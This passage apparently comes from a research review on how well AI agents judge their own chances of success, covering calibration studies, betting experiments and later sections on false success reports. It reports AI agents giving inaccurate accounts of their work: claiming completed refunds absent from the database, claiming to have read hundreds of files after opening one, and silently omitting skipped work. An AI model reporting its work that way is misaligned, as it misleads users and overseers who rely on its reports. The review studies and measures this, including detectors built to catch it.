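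All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on issues they later solved, which at first improved their AUROC. It also rose, but more slowly, on issues they later failed, and by the later steps this had pulled AUROC below its starting value. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

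In Kaddour and colleagues' runs, by contrast, confidence fell as the work progressed in 71% of GPT's attempts and 97% of Claude's. Three quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate was 17%, ten points below its actual success rate. This is the only average in the table that is too low, and it was no more informative than the ones that were too high. Estimates for attempts that would succeed stayed within about five points of those for attempts that would fail. Claude's estimates dropped slightly more on the successes, by 46 points compared with 38 on the failures.

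Several differences between the two studies could explain why confidence rose in one and fell in the other. Barkan's models judged their own runs, while Kaddour's assessor read another copy's half-finished run, with a prompt that asked whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion. Most unfinished work looks bad to a reader told to look for confusion. The after-run estimates in the table fit this explanation. By then the assessor saw the finished patch without the steps that led to it, and the average for Claude rose from 17% to 61%. The estimate seems to have depended on what the assessor was shown and asked. But the studies also used different Claude models and benchmarks of different difficulty, and neither study varied these factors one at a time.

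Whether an agent seems to become more or less confident during a run can depend on what it is asked. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, the models began by predicting nearly complete success. As they worked, they lowered the share of the task they expected to finish, which made their estimates more accurate but still too high. Yet they were more confident in their final assessments than in their opening forecasts.

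*EmbodiedMonitor* also helps explain why watching an attempt is less useful than it should be. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or undid earlier progress without giving an error message. DeepSeek picked up a mop and reported progress with 99% confidence. The simulator then made it drop the mop, and DeepSeek reported with 99% confidence that nothing had changed. Another model noticed that its hand was empty and concluded that it had eaten the bread, which was in plain view on the floor. Late in their runs, the models overestimated their progress on the task by 11 to 22 percentage points.

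These misreadings affected the forecasts. When a model wrongly reported a step as progress and kept its forecast, its confidence in the forecast still rose, though by less than after real progress. When it changed its forecast after such a step, it raised its expected completion by 31 points on average, while the accuracy of the forecast fell by 27. In effect, the agent treated its own mistaken report as evidence. But several models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, were right more often than their confidence implied when they reported that a step had changed nothing.

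### Halfway through a search

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tracked the confidence of five open-weight models, the largest with a trillion parameters, during long web research. The models answered questions from three benchmarks, using a search engine and a tool for reading pages, and stated their confidence at each step. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 at the last step, over the 15 pairings of model and benchmark, but no more than 0.60 halfway through. Measures computed from the probabilities that a model assigns to its own words, such as perplexity, did worse. Even 90% of the way through, every signal had an AUROC below 0.70. Classifiers that combined five signals did not beat stated confidence alone.

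Their explanation is *path switching*, in which an agent drops one line of search and starts another. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador.

1. The agent searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with 70% and then 65% confidence, and found nothing useful.
2. It switched to headmasters whose students had won a Nobel Prize, with 60% confidence.
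3. It switched again and combined the clues, with 55% confidence.
4. That search led to Francis L. Bartels, the right answer, and confidence climbed from 85% to 95% as the agent checked it.

Confidence was at its lowest just before the search that worked. The earlier confidence figures described lines of search the agent was about to abandon, so they had little to do with its final answer. Li and colleagues counted switches between lines of search by looking for phrases such as "try a different approach". On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find, 87% of runs contained at least one switch, and the average was 8.5. The correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 in the five steps before the last switch, and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. For the model GLM-4.7, AUROC rose after the last switch on easy, medium and hard questions alike (from 0.49 to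 0.74 on the hard ones), so the change was not just due to hard questions producing more switches.

This evidence is only suggestive, because steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has more information. Confidence might have become more informative by then even if switching had nothing to do with it. Li and colleagues' comparison with Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, gives the explanation some independent support. Commands change files, which makes it harder to start over in a new direction. Agents switched about twice per run there, and their halfway AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78. However, a command usually gives clearer feedback than a page of search results, which could produce the same difference.

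In the main experiment, the agents estimated at each step how likely that step was to turn up useful information, not whether the final answer would be right. Li and colleagues therefore tried two other prompts about the final answer. Estimates were again weak early on and improved sharply at the end. This makes the wording unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though the check used only one model and two benchmarks.

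The early part of a run contains some warning signs that the searching agent misses. When another model, GLM-5.1, read the first half of GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs and looked for signs of trouble such as repeated failed searches, its ratings had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence at that point.

Li and colleagues then compared two ways of using confidence. Under one policy, the agent stopped to reflect and replan whenever its confidence dropped below 80% during a run. Under the other, it finished the run and, if its final confidence was below 90%, started again from scratch with a note that its previous answer was probably wrong, up to a limit of ten attempts. For a similar total number of steps, restarting gave more correct answers with both models and on all three benchmarks.

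One reason is that low confidence predicted failure better at the end of a run than halfway through. About 62% of all runs failed. Of the runs with confidence below 80% at the halfway point, 68% went on to fail, so low confidence at that stage added little information. Of the runs below 80% at the end, 95% had failed. That threshold missed more than half of the failures, though, which is a reason to restart when confidence is below 90% instead. The comparison does not isolate the effect of timing, because the restarting agent also got a fresh attempt with a clean context, which would have some value even if restarts were triggered at random.

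### After the work is finished

On code, all three of Kaddour and colleagues' models were slightly worse at telling successes from failures when reviewing the finished patch than before any work began. The differences are small, and none is statistically significant. For GPT, the 95% interval for AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 beforehand and from 0.46 to 0.70 afterwards. If the true difference were zero and the models were independent, all three differences would point the same way one time in four. The study therefore does not establish that agents judge better with less information, but it does make it unlikely that reading the patch helped these assessors very much.

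Kaddour and colleagues suspect that seeing a tidy patch makes an agent more confident, whether or not the patch works. One task required support for a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the attempt, the assessing agent gave a 45% chance of success and named the main risk as getting the setting's exact name right without a reference. After seeing the patch, it raised its estimate to 82% because the "logic seems sound", but the patch failed. Overestimates like this were far more common than underestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%.

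The researchers also tried telling the assessor to look for bugs before giving its estimate. On a task about a missing book identifier, the assessor without this instruction saw a sensible one-line addition and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The assessor told to look for bugs read further, found that another function would still leave the identifier out of the response, and gave the patch a 25% chance. This patch failed too. On average, the instruction lowered estimates by 12 to 15 percentage points and gave the best calibration of any prompt for all three models.

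Because the original estimates were too high, taking 12 points off every one would improve calibration without making the bug-hunting reviewer any better at picking out bad patches. If the instruction helps the reviewer find real faults, it should lower the estimates for bad patches more than those for good ones. Kaddour and colleagues therefore measured the average drop for each group separately.

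| | Drop on patches that passed | Drop on patches that failed | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The instruction to hunt for bugs only made GPT more pessimistic. Rescaling the estimates from the ordinary review gave better calibration and would cost less, at $0.23 per patch instead of $0.52. The instruction seems to have helped Gemini and Claude find some real faults, but with only 22 successes for Gemini and 27 for Claude, chance could plausibly explain both gaps (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

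### Why the last estimate is good for search and poor for patches

The gap between an AUROC of 0.85 for search and at most 0.58 for ordinary patch review is probably due in part to what the agent can see at the end. A research question often lists several conditions, so an agent has good reason to be confident if it has found an answer that meets them all, and to be doubtful if it has run out of ideas. In Li and colleagues' runs, final confidence was 15 points higher than the average over the first 70% of the run when the answer was right, and 6 points lower when it was wrong.

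Bad code often gives no such sign. *FeatureArc* includes 239 stages in which the agent started from sound code and passed all its own tests, which covered every stated criterion, but failed the hidden tests for the new behaviour. More than half of these failures came from wrong logic or a misread specification. Tasks in everyday apps fall between code review and search. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.72 for four models on AppWorld, a benchmark of such tasks, and notes that failed attempts there look clean. Its own method, which estimates confidence from the results of past attempts, reaches 0.86.

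Code can't be the whole explanation, because the final AUROC on Terminal-Bench was between 0.79 and 0.87. Those agents judged their own work after running commands and reading the output, whereas Kaddour's assessors could only read. That restriction may matter more than the subject of the task.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rated incorrect code more favourably in the conversation that had produced it than in a fresh one. Kaddour's assessors started fresh, which should have helped them, but they still did badly. They could no longer run the code or see the record of how it was written, and this probably hurt them more than the fresh start helped. No study here has compared, on the same attempts, assessors that start fresh with assessors that continue the original conversation.

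Errors in SWE-bench Pro must also account for some of the gap, since OpenAI considers about 30% of its tasks broken. Suppose an assessor has a true AUROC of 0.80, and 15% of the recorded successes and 15% of the recorded failures are wrong, regardless of the assessor's confidence. The AUROC's distance above 0.5 is then multiplied by 0.85 + 0.85 − 1, or 0.7, which gives a measured AUROC of 0.71. Mislabelling on that scale seriously distorts the measurement, but it wouldn't lower a good assessor's AUROC to 0.58.

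An agent can be overconfident on average and still give higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked at questions that a small model got wrong both with and without tools. Training it to search the web raised its average confidence in wrong answers on one set of questions from 86% to 97%. Training it to run code lowered the figure on a set of mathematics problems from 97% to 89%. These results don't contradict the good results for search, because they measure overconfidence, not discrimination. They also may not carry over to current agents, since the model had only three billion parameters. Li and colleagues' agents discriminated well, with the AUROC of 0.85, but were poorly calibrated, with an average final confidence of 65% and a calibration error of 0.34. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking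 in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise finds stated confidence useful for ranking but not as a probability. It tested three ways of prompting agents for their confidence, and all three gave estimates above the observed success rate.

### Do newer models know themselves better?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, asked 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 for their confidence after each task. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, and the Claude models did particularly well. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, where agents handle customer-service requests, but not on GAIA, where they browse the web and work with files. On GAIA, some of the latest models were worse than older ones. Measured calibration also improved markedly when the researchers kept only the 26 of 50 τ-bench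 airline tasks that had passed an independent check, because errors in the answer key no longer made agents look overconfident about correct work.

The even newer models in *EmbodiedMonitor* were still generally overconfident. Their assessments after the task had calibration errors of 0.09 to 0.35 and AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.86. Larger models were not always better calibrated than smaller ones in the same family. GPT-6.1 Terra was better calibrated than the larger GPT-6.1 Sol at every stage, and it completed more of the tasks. Simple rescaling of confidence against known outcomes reduced the calibration error of all eight models, so much of the remaining overconfidence is regular enough for an operator to correct.

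Neither study repeats Kaddour's test on long coding tasks with the strongest models of late 2026, so the gap between 73% and 35% may not apply to them. A smaller gap in newer models could come from a higher success rate alone, without any improvement in their ability to tell which attempts failed. An agent that always estimates a 75% chance of success is overconfident by 40 points if it succeeds 35% of the time. If a better model gives the same estimate and succeeds 80% of the time, it is underconfident by 5 points. Calibration error falls from 0.40 to 0.05, even though the better model still gives the same estimate for successful and failed attempts.

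## How agents change their confidence after a run of successes and failures

An agent that learns the result of each task in a session could use those results to correct its estimated chance of success on the next one. Barkan and colleagues tested this with the dollar contracts described earlier. In each of 512 runs, a model received nine short Python tasks, one at a time. For each task, it estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined the contract. If it accepted, it submitted code and was told whether the code was right. If it declined, it earned nothing and got no feedback. Everything from earlier tasks stayed in its context.

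The researchers used only tasks that every model had solved (271) or every model had failed (193), so that they could fix the success rate at one half. Nine contracts, each solvable or unsolvable, can come in 2⁹ = 512 patterns. Each pattern appeared once, so the next contract was equally likely to be solvable or unsolvable, whatever had come before.

A contract accepted at confidence *p* is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 dollars on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 50%. A model that accepts every contract wins a dollar on half of them and loses a dollar on the other half, so it earns nothing. With perfect foresight, it would accept only the solvable half and earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

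GPT 4.1 accepted contracts at almost the same rate throughout, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptances to about half by the fifth contract, although its stated confidence fell much less, and its profit rose. Sonnet did not get better at distinguishing solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, but a model can profit from the ability it already has by accepting fewer contracts. For example, 70% of the tasks in a model's more confident half might be solvable. If it accepts everything, that ranking adds nothing to its profit. If it accepts only the more confident half, it succeeds on 35 of every 100 contracts offered and fails on 15, for a profit of 20 cents per contract offered.

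The other Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also earned much more by the end, mostly by declining contracts more often. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnets. No model's average confidence fell to 50%. Some of Sonnet's change may come from following the prompt, which encouraged caution. Its instructions included a line that accepting a contract and failing "indicates that you were overconfident", with no matching advice about successes.

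The researchers tested these 2024 and 2025 models with hidden reasoning switched off, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the strongest models of late 2026. In newer work on other tasks, models similarly learned more about their overall accuracy than about which tasks they would fail. In a memory test in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), corrective feedback lowered models' confidence, but their confidence did not track which answers were right. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) trained models on their own accuracy. Each model learned its overall accuracy, but learned no more about which kinds of task were hard for it than it would have from another model's results.

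### Less confident or more cautious

A model may decline more contracts because its confidence has fallen or because its confidence threshold for accepting has risen. To separate the two, Barkan and colleagues grouped the contracts by the model's profit at the time of the offer. For each group, they found the threshold that best predicted the model's decisions, and these thresholds predicted nearly all of the decisions.

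The thresholds also show how much a model's choices count a loss against a gain. Suppose a model with no profit yet accepts only above 80%. At exactly 80% it is indifferent, so a lost dollar must weigh four times as much as a gained one. In general,

*p*·*u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*)·*u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*),

where *w* is the profit so far, *p* is the threshold at that profit, and *u* is the value that the model's choices imply for each level of profit. By this measure every model was risk-averse at every level of profit, though most were less so once they had lost more than two dollars.

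A high threshold explains how a small loss of confidence can halve acceptances. If most of a model's estimates are near 85% and its threshold is 80%, a ten-point drop puts most of them below the threshold, even if the model is no more cautious than before.

The models chose roughly rationally given their inflated estimates, but correcting those estimates alone could backfire for a cautious model, because its caution had been partly offsetting its overconfidence. If it kept its 80% threshold once its estimates were accurate, it would turn down a contract with a true 70% chance of success, even though that contract is worth 40 cents on average.

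The high threshold might also have a cause other than risk aversion. A model that reports 80% confidence but acts as though its chance of success were 50% would make the same choices as a risk-averse one. Offering it bets with known odds would help to tell these explanations apart. If it accepts a lottery with a 60% chance of winning but refuses a contract it rates at 75%, it is discounting its own estimate. The models also gave their confidence and their decision on the same line, confidence first, which may have made them look more consistent than they were. But *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) collected confidence before offering the choice to answer or abstain, and still found a link between confidence and commitment.

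Barkan kept the stakes fixed, but models adjust poorly when the stakes change. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a right answer, a varying penalty for a wrong one, and zero for not answering. With a penalty of λ points, answering is worthwhile only when confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100. The models, which included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, answered almost every question whatever the penalty. On very hard exam questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's decisions were consistent with its own confidence only 26% of the time. When the researchers applied the right threshold for it, its average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. This was still below the zero it would have scored by never answering, because its confidence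 was inflated.

### What eight results should do to an estimate

By the ninth contract, a model that had accepted every contract would have eight results, four of them successes on average. How much these results should change its estimate depends on how many earlier attempts the starting estimate counts as. The table uses an invented starting estimate of 80%.

| Weight of the starting estimate | After 0 successes in 8 | After 4 in 8 | After 8 in 8 |
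|---|---|---|---|
| 5 attempts | 31% | 62% | 92% |
| 20 attempts | 57% | 71% | 86% |
| 100 attempts | 74% | 78% | 81% |

GPT 4.1's nearly constant confidence fits only a belief as strong as the one in the bottom row. Only a long record on similar tasks would justify such a belief, and a model with that record would be unlikely to start 30 points too high. If its true success rate were 80%, four or more failures in eight attempts would happen only about 6% of the time. Sonnet's modest drop is easier to defend because Sonnet declined many contracts. It therefore saw fewer than eight results, probably with more successes than failures, and had less reason to revise its confidence.

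Barkan and colleagues report averages over all histories, which don't show whether a model's confidence followed its own results. A model that lowered every estimate by nine percentage points, regardless of its results, would have the same average as the Bayesian in the middle row, whose final estimate ranges from 57% to 86% depending on its results. Comparing runs that began with many failures to runs that began with few would distinguish the two.

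### Replaying a scored record

A model given only its raw history has to infer its own bias. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) told models their bias directly. Four models each answered 50 multiple-choice questions designed to catch common misconceptions, and stated their confidence in each answer. At 90% confidence, a right answer earned 55 points and a wrong one lost 87. At 99%, a right answer earned 60 and a wrong one lost 187. The models were then tested on other subjects, and read a replay of the game before each new question. The replay listed every round's confidence, result and score, the running accuracy and average confidence, and remarks such as "You are currently overconfident."

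| Added to the prompt | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| Record of the game | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| Request to reason step by step | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.677 |

Most of the improvement came from reasoning, which raised accuracy by 14 points and so brought it closer to the success rate the models had predicted. The record reduced calibration error by 0.03 to 0.04 with or without reasoning and had no consistent effect on discrimination.

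The record also transferred poorly to tasks where the model was much more overconfident. In one game, LLaMA-3.1-8B's average confidence was 83%, 18 points above its accuracy of 65%. On school mathematics without step-by-step reasoning, it got 13% right and had a calibration error of 0.83. Reading its record reduced that error only to 0.77.

The models gained little from extra evidence, although a hundred results measure a bias far more precisely than ten. Ten rounds worked about as well as fifty, and in three of the four combinations of model and subject that Fang and colleagues tried, a hundred rounds gave worse calibration than ten. The scoring rule also made little difference. In one variant, the points won or lost grew in proportion to the stated confidence. A model with a 70% chance of being right would score best under this rule by claiming maximum confidence, although Fang and colleagues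 describe the rule as rewarding honesty. Average calibration error was only 0.011 worse with this variant. The models seem to have learned that they were overconfident, but not by how much or which answers would score best.

### Good results against bad, recent against old

Several groups have studied how models learn from results by having them choose repeatedly between two options. In *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) had Claude 1.3 play slot machines. They fitted its choices with a formula in which each result moves the estimate for a machine part of the way towards that result. The estimate moved 87% of the way when the result was better than expected and 10% when it was worse. From an estimate of 50%, one win would raise it to 94%, while one loss would lower it only to 45%. An agent that judged its own competence this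 way and succeeded half the time would, on average, estimate its success rate at about 90%.

The asymmetry reversed for machines Claude had not chosen and vanished when the prompt said someone else had played. A small network trained only to win such games learned the same asymmetry, so it may help an agent choose machines even though it distorts probability estimates. Schubert and colleagues did not study agents' records of their own work, but their result suggests a simple experiment: show an agent its own record as if it belonged to another agent.

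*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) found that two small models based their choices mostly on the latest result. They took whichever option had just given the better result in 78% to 91% of rounds, compared with 67% for people. In one game, a risky option gave one point nine times in ten and otherwise lost ten points, which made it worse on average than an alternative that always gave zero. The models chose the risky option in 74% to 90% of rounds, and a ten-point loss made them less likely to choose it for only about one round. An agent that learned this way would soon stop taking a rare but disastrous failure into account.

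In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) found nearly the opposite. With the least random settings, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek switched options after at most 10% of losses. Horowitz and Plonsky tested different models and also showed them what the rejected option would have paid, so most rounds had an obvious winner. In all these games the models had to reply at once with a single letter and had no chance to count their results. An agent that can reason or run code could add them up.

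Studies of how models update beliefs about things other than their own competence also disagree on whether models update too much or too little. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), the first batch of experimental data overwrote most of the models' prior beliefs. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) reports that strong evidence that a patient was getting worse moved estimates about 20 points more than matched evidence of improvement. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), a model gave contrary advice 2.6 times the weight that Bayes' rule allows. But every model in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) changed its beliefs too little. An operator who wants to correct how an agent reacts to its own results will therefore have to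 measure that reaction directly.

### A table or the raw history

None of these studies tests whether a table of past results or the raw history is a better guide to an agent's own competence. The closest is by Horowitz and Plonsky, who gave some models only the conversation so far and others a full list of past results with every question. Models given the list still had to do the arithmetic themselves. In a game where one option was never worse than the other, Gemini chose that option 96% of the time with the list and 67% without. In another game, GPT chose the better option 33% of the time with the list and 49% without.

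A table with the totals already calculated should help more, especially in long sessions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models roughly followed Bayes' rule when revising their beliefs early in a game, but followed it less closely as the game went on. A row might read "database tasks: 12 attempts, average confidence 85%, 6 successes". Separate rows for each kind of task would guard against the transfer problem that LLaMA had. The table should also include what checked the results, since a lenient test suite can pass failed attempts, and it should leave out tasks the agent declined, which have no result.

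An agent can't learn from counts alone which of two database tasks is harder, so it also needs individual cases. *Critic Experience Bank* (2026) stores each action an agent took, the confidence a judging model gave it beforehand, and a label added afterwards for whether it helped. Before a new action, the software retrieves similar past actions, both helpful and unhelpful, and shows them to the judge. This gave the best or equal-best calibration and discrimination in all twelve combinations of four benchmarks and three judging models. Another model supplies the labels, so its mistakes enter the record too. Still, the method improved discrimination, which the general records in Barkan's and Fang's experiments mostly failed to do, and that is a good reason to give an agent similar past cases alongside its counts.

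## When agents report success that did not happen

When nobody else checks an agent's work, its final report is the only judgment of whether it succeeded. A user may accept the work because of it, and the agent may load it from memory in a later session as evidence of what it can do. Reports can mislead in several ways, and researchers count them differently.

A *false success* is a failed attempt that the agent reports as a success. Laksh Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* describes an airline agent that tells a customer the reservation has been updated and a $686 refund is on its way, when the database has no record of either.

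An agent *overclaims* when it reports work that its own record shows it did not do, even if the result is right. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 to vet 240 files of mathematical proofs. In one run, the model opened only one file but reported that it had read all 240 in full.

An agent makes an *undisclosed omission* when it states nothing false but doesn't mention work it skipped. GPT-5.6-terra opened 136 of the 221 files in a payments service and wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but an agent can compile a file without reading it, and GPT-5.6-terra never disclosed that it hadn't opened the other 85.

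In an *honest failure*, the agent admits it did not finish. Claude Opus 5, given the same 240 proofs, said it had read 74 of them line by line. It described 113 unread files in one folder as "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

A report can also be false even when the task succeeded. In one of the coding sessions that Yang and colleagues examined for unfaithful work reports, an agent correctly created and committed four new to-do files, but then reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, when it had gone from 6 to 10.

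### How often agents report failures as successes

Advani analysed 9,876 attempts by eight models at τ²-bench, the successor to the τ-bench customer-service benchmark. Software checked the database after each attempt and found it in the wrong state after 1,730 of them.

| Domain | Failed attempts | Agent reported success | Agent admitted failure or handed over | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
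| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also check the state of things, whereas in the other two domains only the agent can act on the database. It is harder for an agent to falsely claim that a phone works when the customer can test it. Advani hypothesizes that independent checking may suppress false successes. However, telecom is the only domain with such checking, it differs from the other two in many ways, and its 3% figure is based on 15 cases.

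False success reports varied as much across models as across domains. GPT-5.2 reported 13% of its failures as successes, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking reported 79%. In its written reasoning for these cases, Qwen argued that the requested action should have worked instead of checking the database, and then reported that it had worked.

Advani's other data came from AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday app tasks, where an agent ends an attempt by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Agents wrote "success" on 75.8% of 1,879 failed attempts. That figure excludes two agent designs that always wrote "success" when they finished, and all attempts that ended without a status. The models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, were also much older than those in the customer-service data.

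Reports of success were weak evidence even from the agents that sometimes admitted failure. These agents marked 2,014 attempts as successes, but only 589 (29%) had succeeded. All 454 attempts that they marked as failures had failed. A reported success therefore multiplied the odds of real success by only 1.3.

### Spotting a false success in the record

Advani labelled the τ²-bench failures by searching the agent's last message for set phrases. A message counted as a false success if it contained a completion phrase, such as "successfully" or "has been", and no phrase such as "I cannot". It counted as an honest failure if it contained only the second kind of phrase, and as unclear if it contained both kinds or neither. In a manual check of 200 labelled attempts, the labels matched human judgment 91.5% of the time.

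Advani then trained simple classifiers to tell false successes from real ones using the frequency of words and word pairs. The classifiers reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks that were not in the training data. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better.

Because the labels depend on wording and the classifiers read wording, they might only have rediscovered the search phrases. Three checks address this.

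- Removing the 30 most informative words or word pairs lowered AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.939, on an easier split where the same tasks could appear in training and testing.
- Training on everything except the closing message gave 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the closing message alone.
- In AppWorld, the label came from the status field and the classifier saw only the sequence of calls to the apps. Its AUROC was 0.95.

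These checks make pure circularity unlikely, but a classifier could still use the domain as a shortcut. Telecom supplied 44% of the real successes and only 15 of the 616 false ones, so a classifier that flagged everything outside telecom would have an AUROC of about 0.71 on the full data. Domain can't fully explain the results, because a classifier also reached 0.83 on a smaller sample that Advani balanced across domains. But classifiers trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, averaged only 0.66 to 0.70, so much of what they learned was specific to a domain.

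Language models did worse as judges. Advani asked five of them, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, to decide from the record of an attempt whether the agent had completed the task. No judge exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 under any of five prompts. Showing three of the judges the full task specification, including the list of expected actions, didn't help. The best result was Sonnet's 0.64, when Advani deleted the agent's closing message. With the message included, Sonnet scored 0.58.

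The judges' bias toward confident endings is clearest when they compare honest failures with false successes. A perfect judge would rate both as equally likely to have failed, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. These judges scored between 0.18 and 0.30 because they usually rated the failure that the agent had admitted as more likely to be a failure.

Two of Advani's other comparisons are weaker than they look. The judges scored at most 0.54 on AppWorld, but that sample contained only failed attempts, so a perfect judge would have scored 0.5. Advani also reports that flagging the most suspicious tenth of attempts catches 72% of false successes with a classifier and 13% with the best judge. Judging by the published precision figures, false successes made up about 7% of the attempts the classifier ranked and 45% of those the judge ranked. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of the attempts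 could have caught only about 22% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes, so 0.83 against 0.64 is the fairer comparison.

A newer model did much better when it had to check each claim separately. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that splits a report into claims and compares each one with the record of what the agent did. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were right. On the same records, the same model without guidance found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were right. Advani's judges were older models that gave a single verdict on a whole attempt, and they were tested on different data, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement over them comes from the method.

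### Claims to have read files that the agent never opened

OverclaimBench, a test suite by Smyth and colleagues, checks only whether an agent did what it reported, not whether the work was right. Twelve models each attempted five review tasks 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The tasks covered a billing service, an infrastructure configuration, a payments service about to ship, the collection of proofs, and a software team's backlog, each with 100 to 519 files. Every task was feasible, and all the files fit comfortably in the context of the eight proprietary models. The prompt included a request to explain the scope of the review.

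A file counted as opened if one line found in no other file appeared in the results of tool calls made by the agent or a subagent (another agent to which it had delegated part of the work). Even by this lenient standard, agents left files unopened in 67.9% of runs. The report misled the user in 80.4% of those runs, with 52.8% claiming a complete review and 27.5% not disclosing the gap.

Ranking models only by their outright false statements would be misleading, because failing to mention unfinished work also misleads users. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in 9.8% of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate of any model, but it didn't mention the gap in another 65.9%. Claude Opus 5 made the false claim in 59.0% of its incomplete runs, but had no runs where it simply left the gap unmentioned. Opus therefore misled users less often overall, even though it made false claims more often.

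The researchers planted defects in the files, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off, and recorded which defects each report mentioned.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and did not disclose it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

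Smyth and colleagues emphasise that overclaiming reviews missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of reviews that opened every file, but this compares incomplete reviews with complete ones. Incomplete reviews as a whole missed 57.5% of defects, almost the same share as the overclaiming ones, so the overclaiming reviews were not unusually poor for incomplete work. Detection depended on reading the relevant code. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not.

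Agents missed the most defects in the reviews where they admitted to gaps, partly because many of those reviews covered the proofs, where defects were hard to spot. But readers of those reviews knew there were gaps. Of all the defects that agents missed, 58% were in incomplete reviews where the agents didn't mention the gaps or denied them.

In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required agents to use subagents or forbade it. Agents that delegated opened 97.3% of the files on average, compared with 86.9% for solo agents, and reported 69.6% of the defects, compared with 49.9%. Among incomplete reviews, however, the share with misleading reports was higher with delegation, at 93.8% compared with 80.7%. Users still received fewer misleading reports from delegated reviews (183 from 600, compared with 276 from 600 solo reviews) because far fewer of them were incomplete.

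The higher share may partly reflect the kind of gap that remained. An agent that works alone has evidence of what it skipped in its own context, but an agent that delegates may not know that a subagent skipped a file. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

These rates should not be applied to agents' work in general. They come from only five tasks, which is a small sample however often the agents repeat them. The researchers also designed the tasks to bring out overclaiming, mostly by trying them on Claude Opus. Simpler collections of files did not reliably produce it, so they made the collections larger and scattered the evidence for each defect. However, the benchmark's lenient scoring lowers the rates. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol reported that it had read all 240 proofs and found all three defects, though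 only 57% of the lines had reached its context. The run did not count as an overclaim because the model had seen at least one line of every file.

### Real work with the wrong conclusion

Yang and colleagues examined 435 reports from everyday coding sessions that developers had agreed to share. Of these, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support. This figure can't be compared directly with Advani's 45% or Smyth's 80%, which cover only failed or incomplete work. Yang's sample also includes successful work, and it counts a report even if only one detail is wrong.

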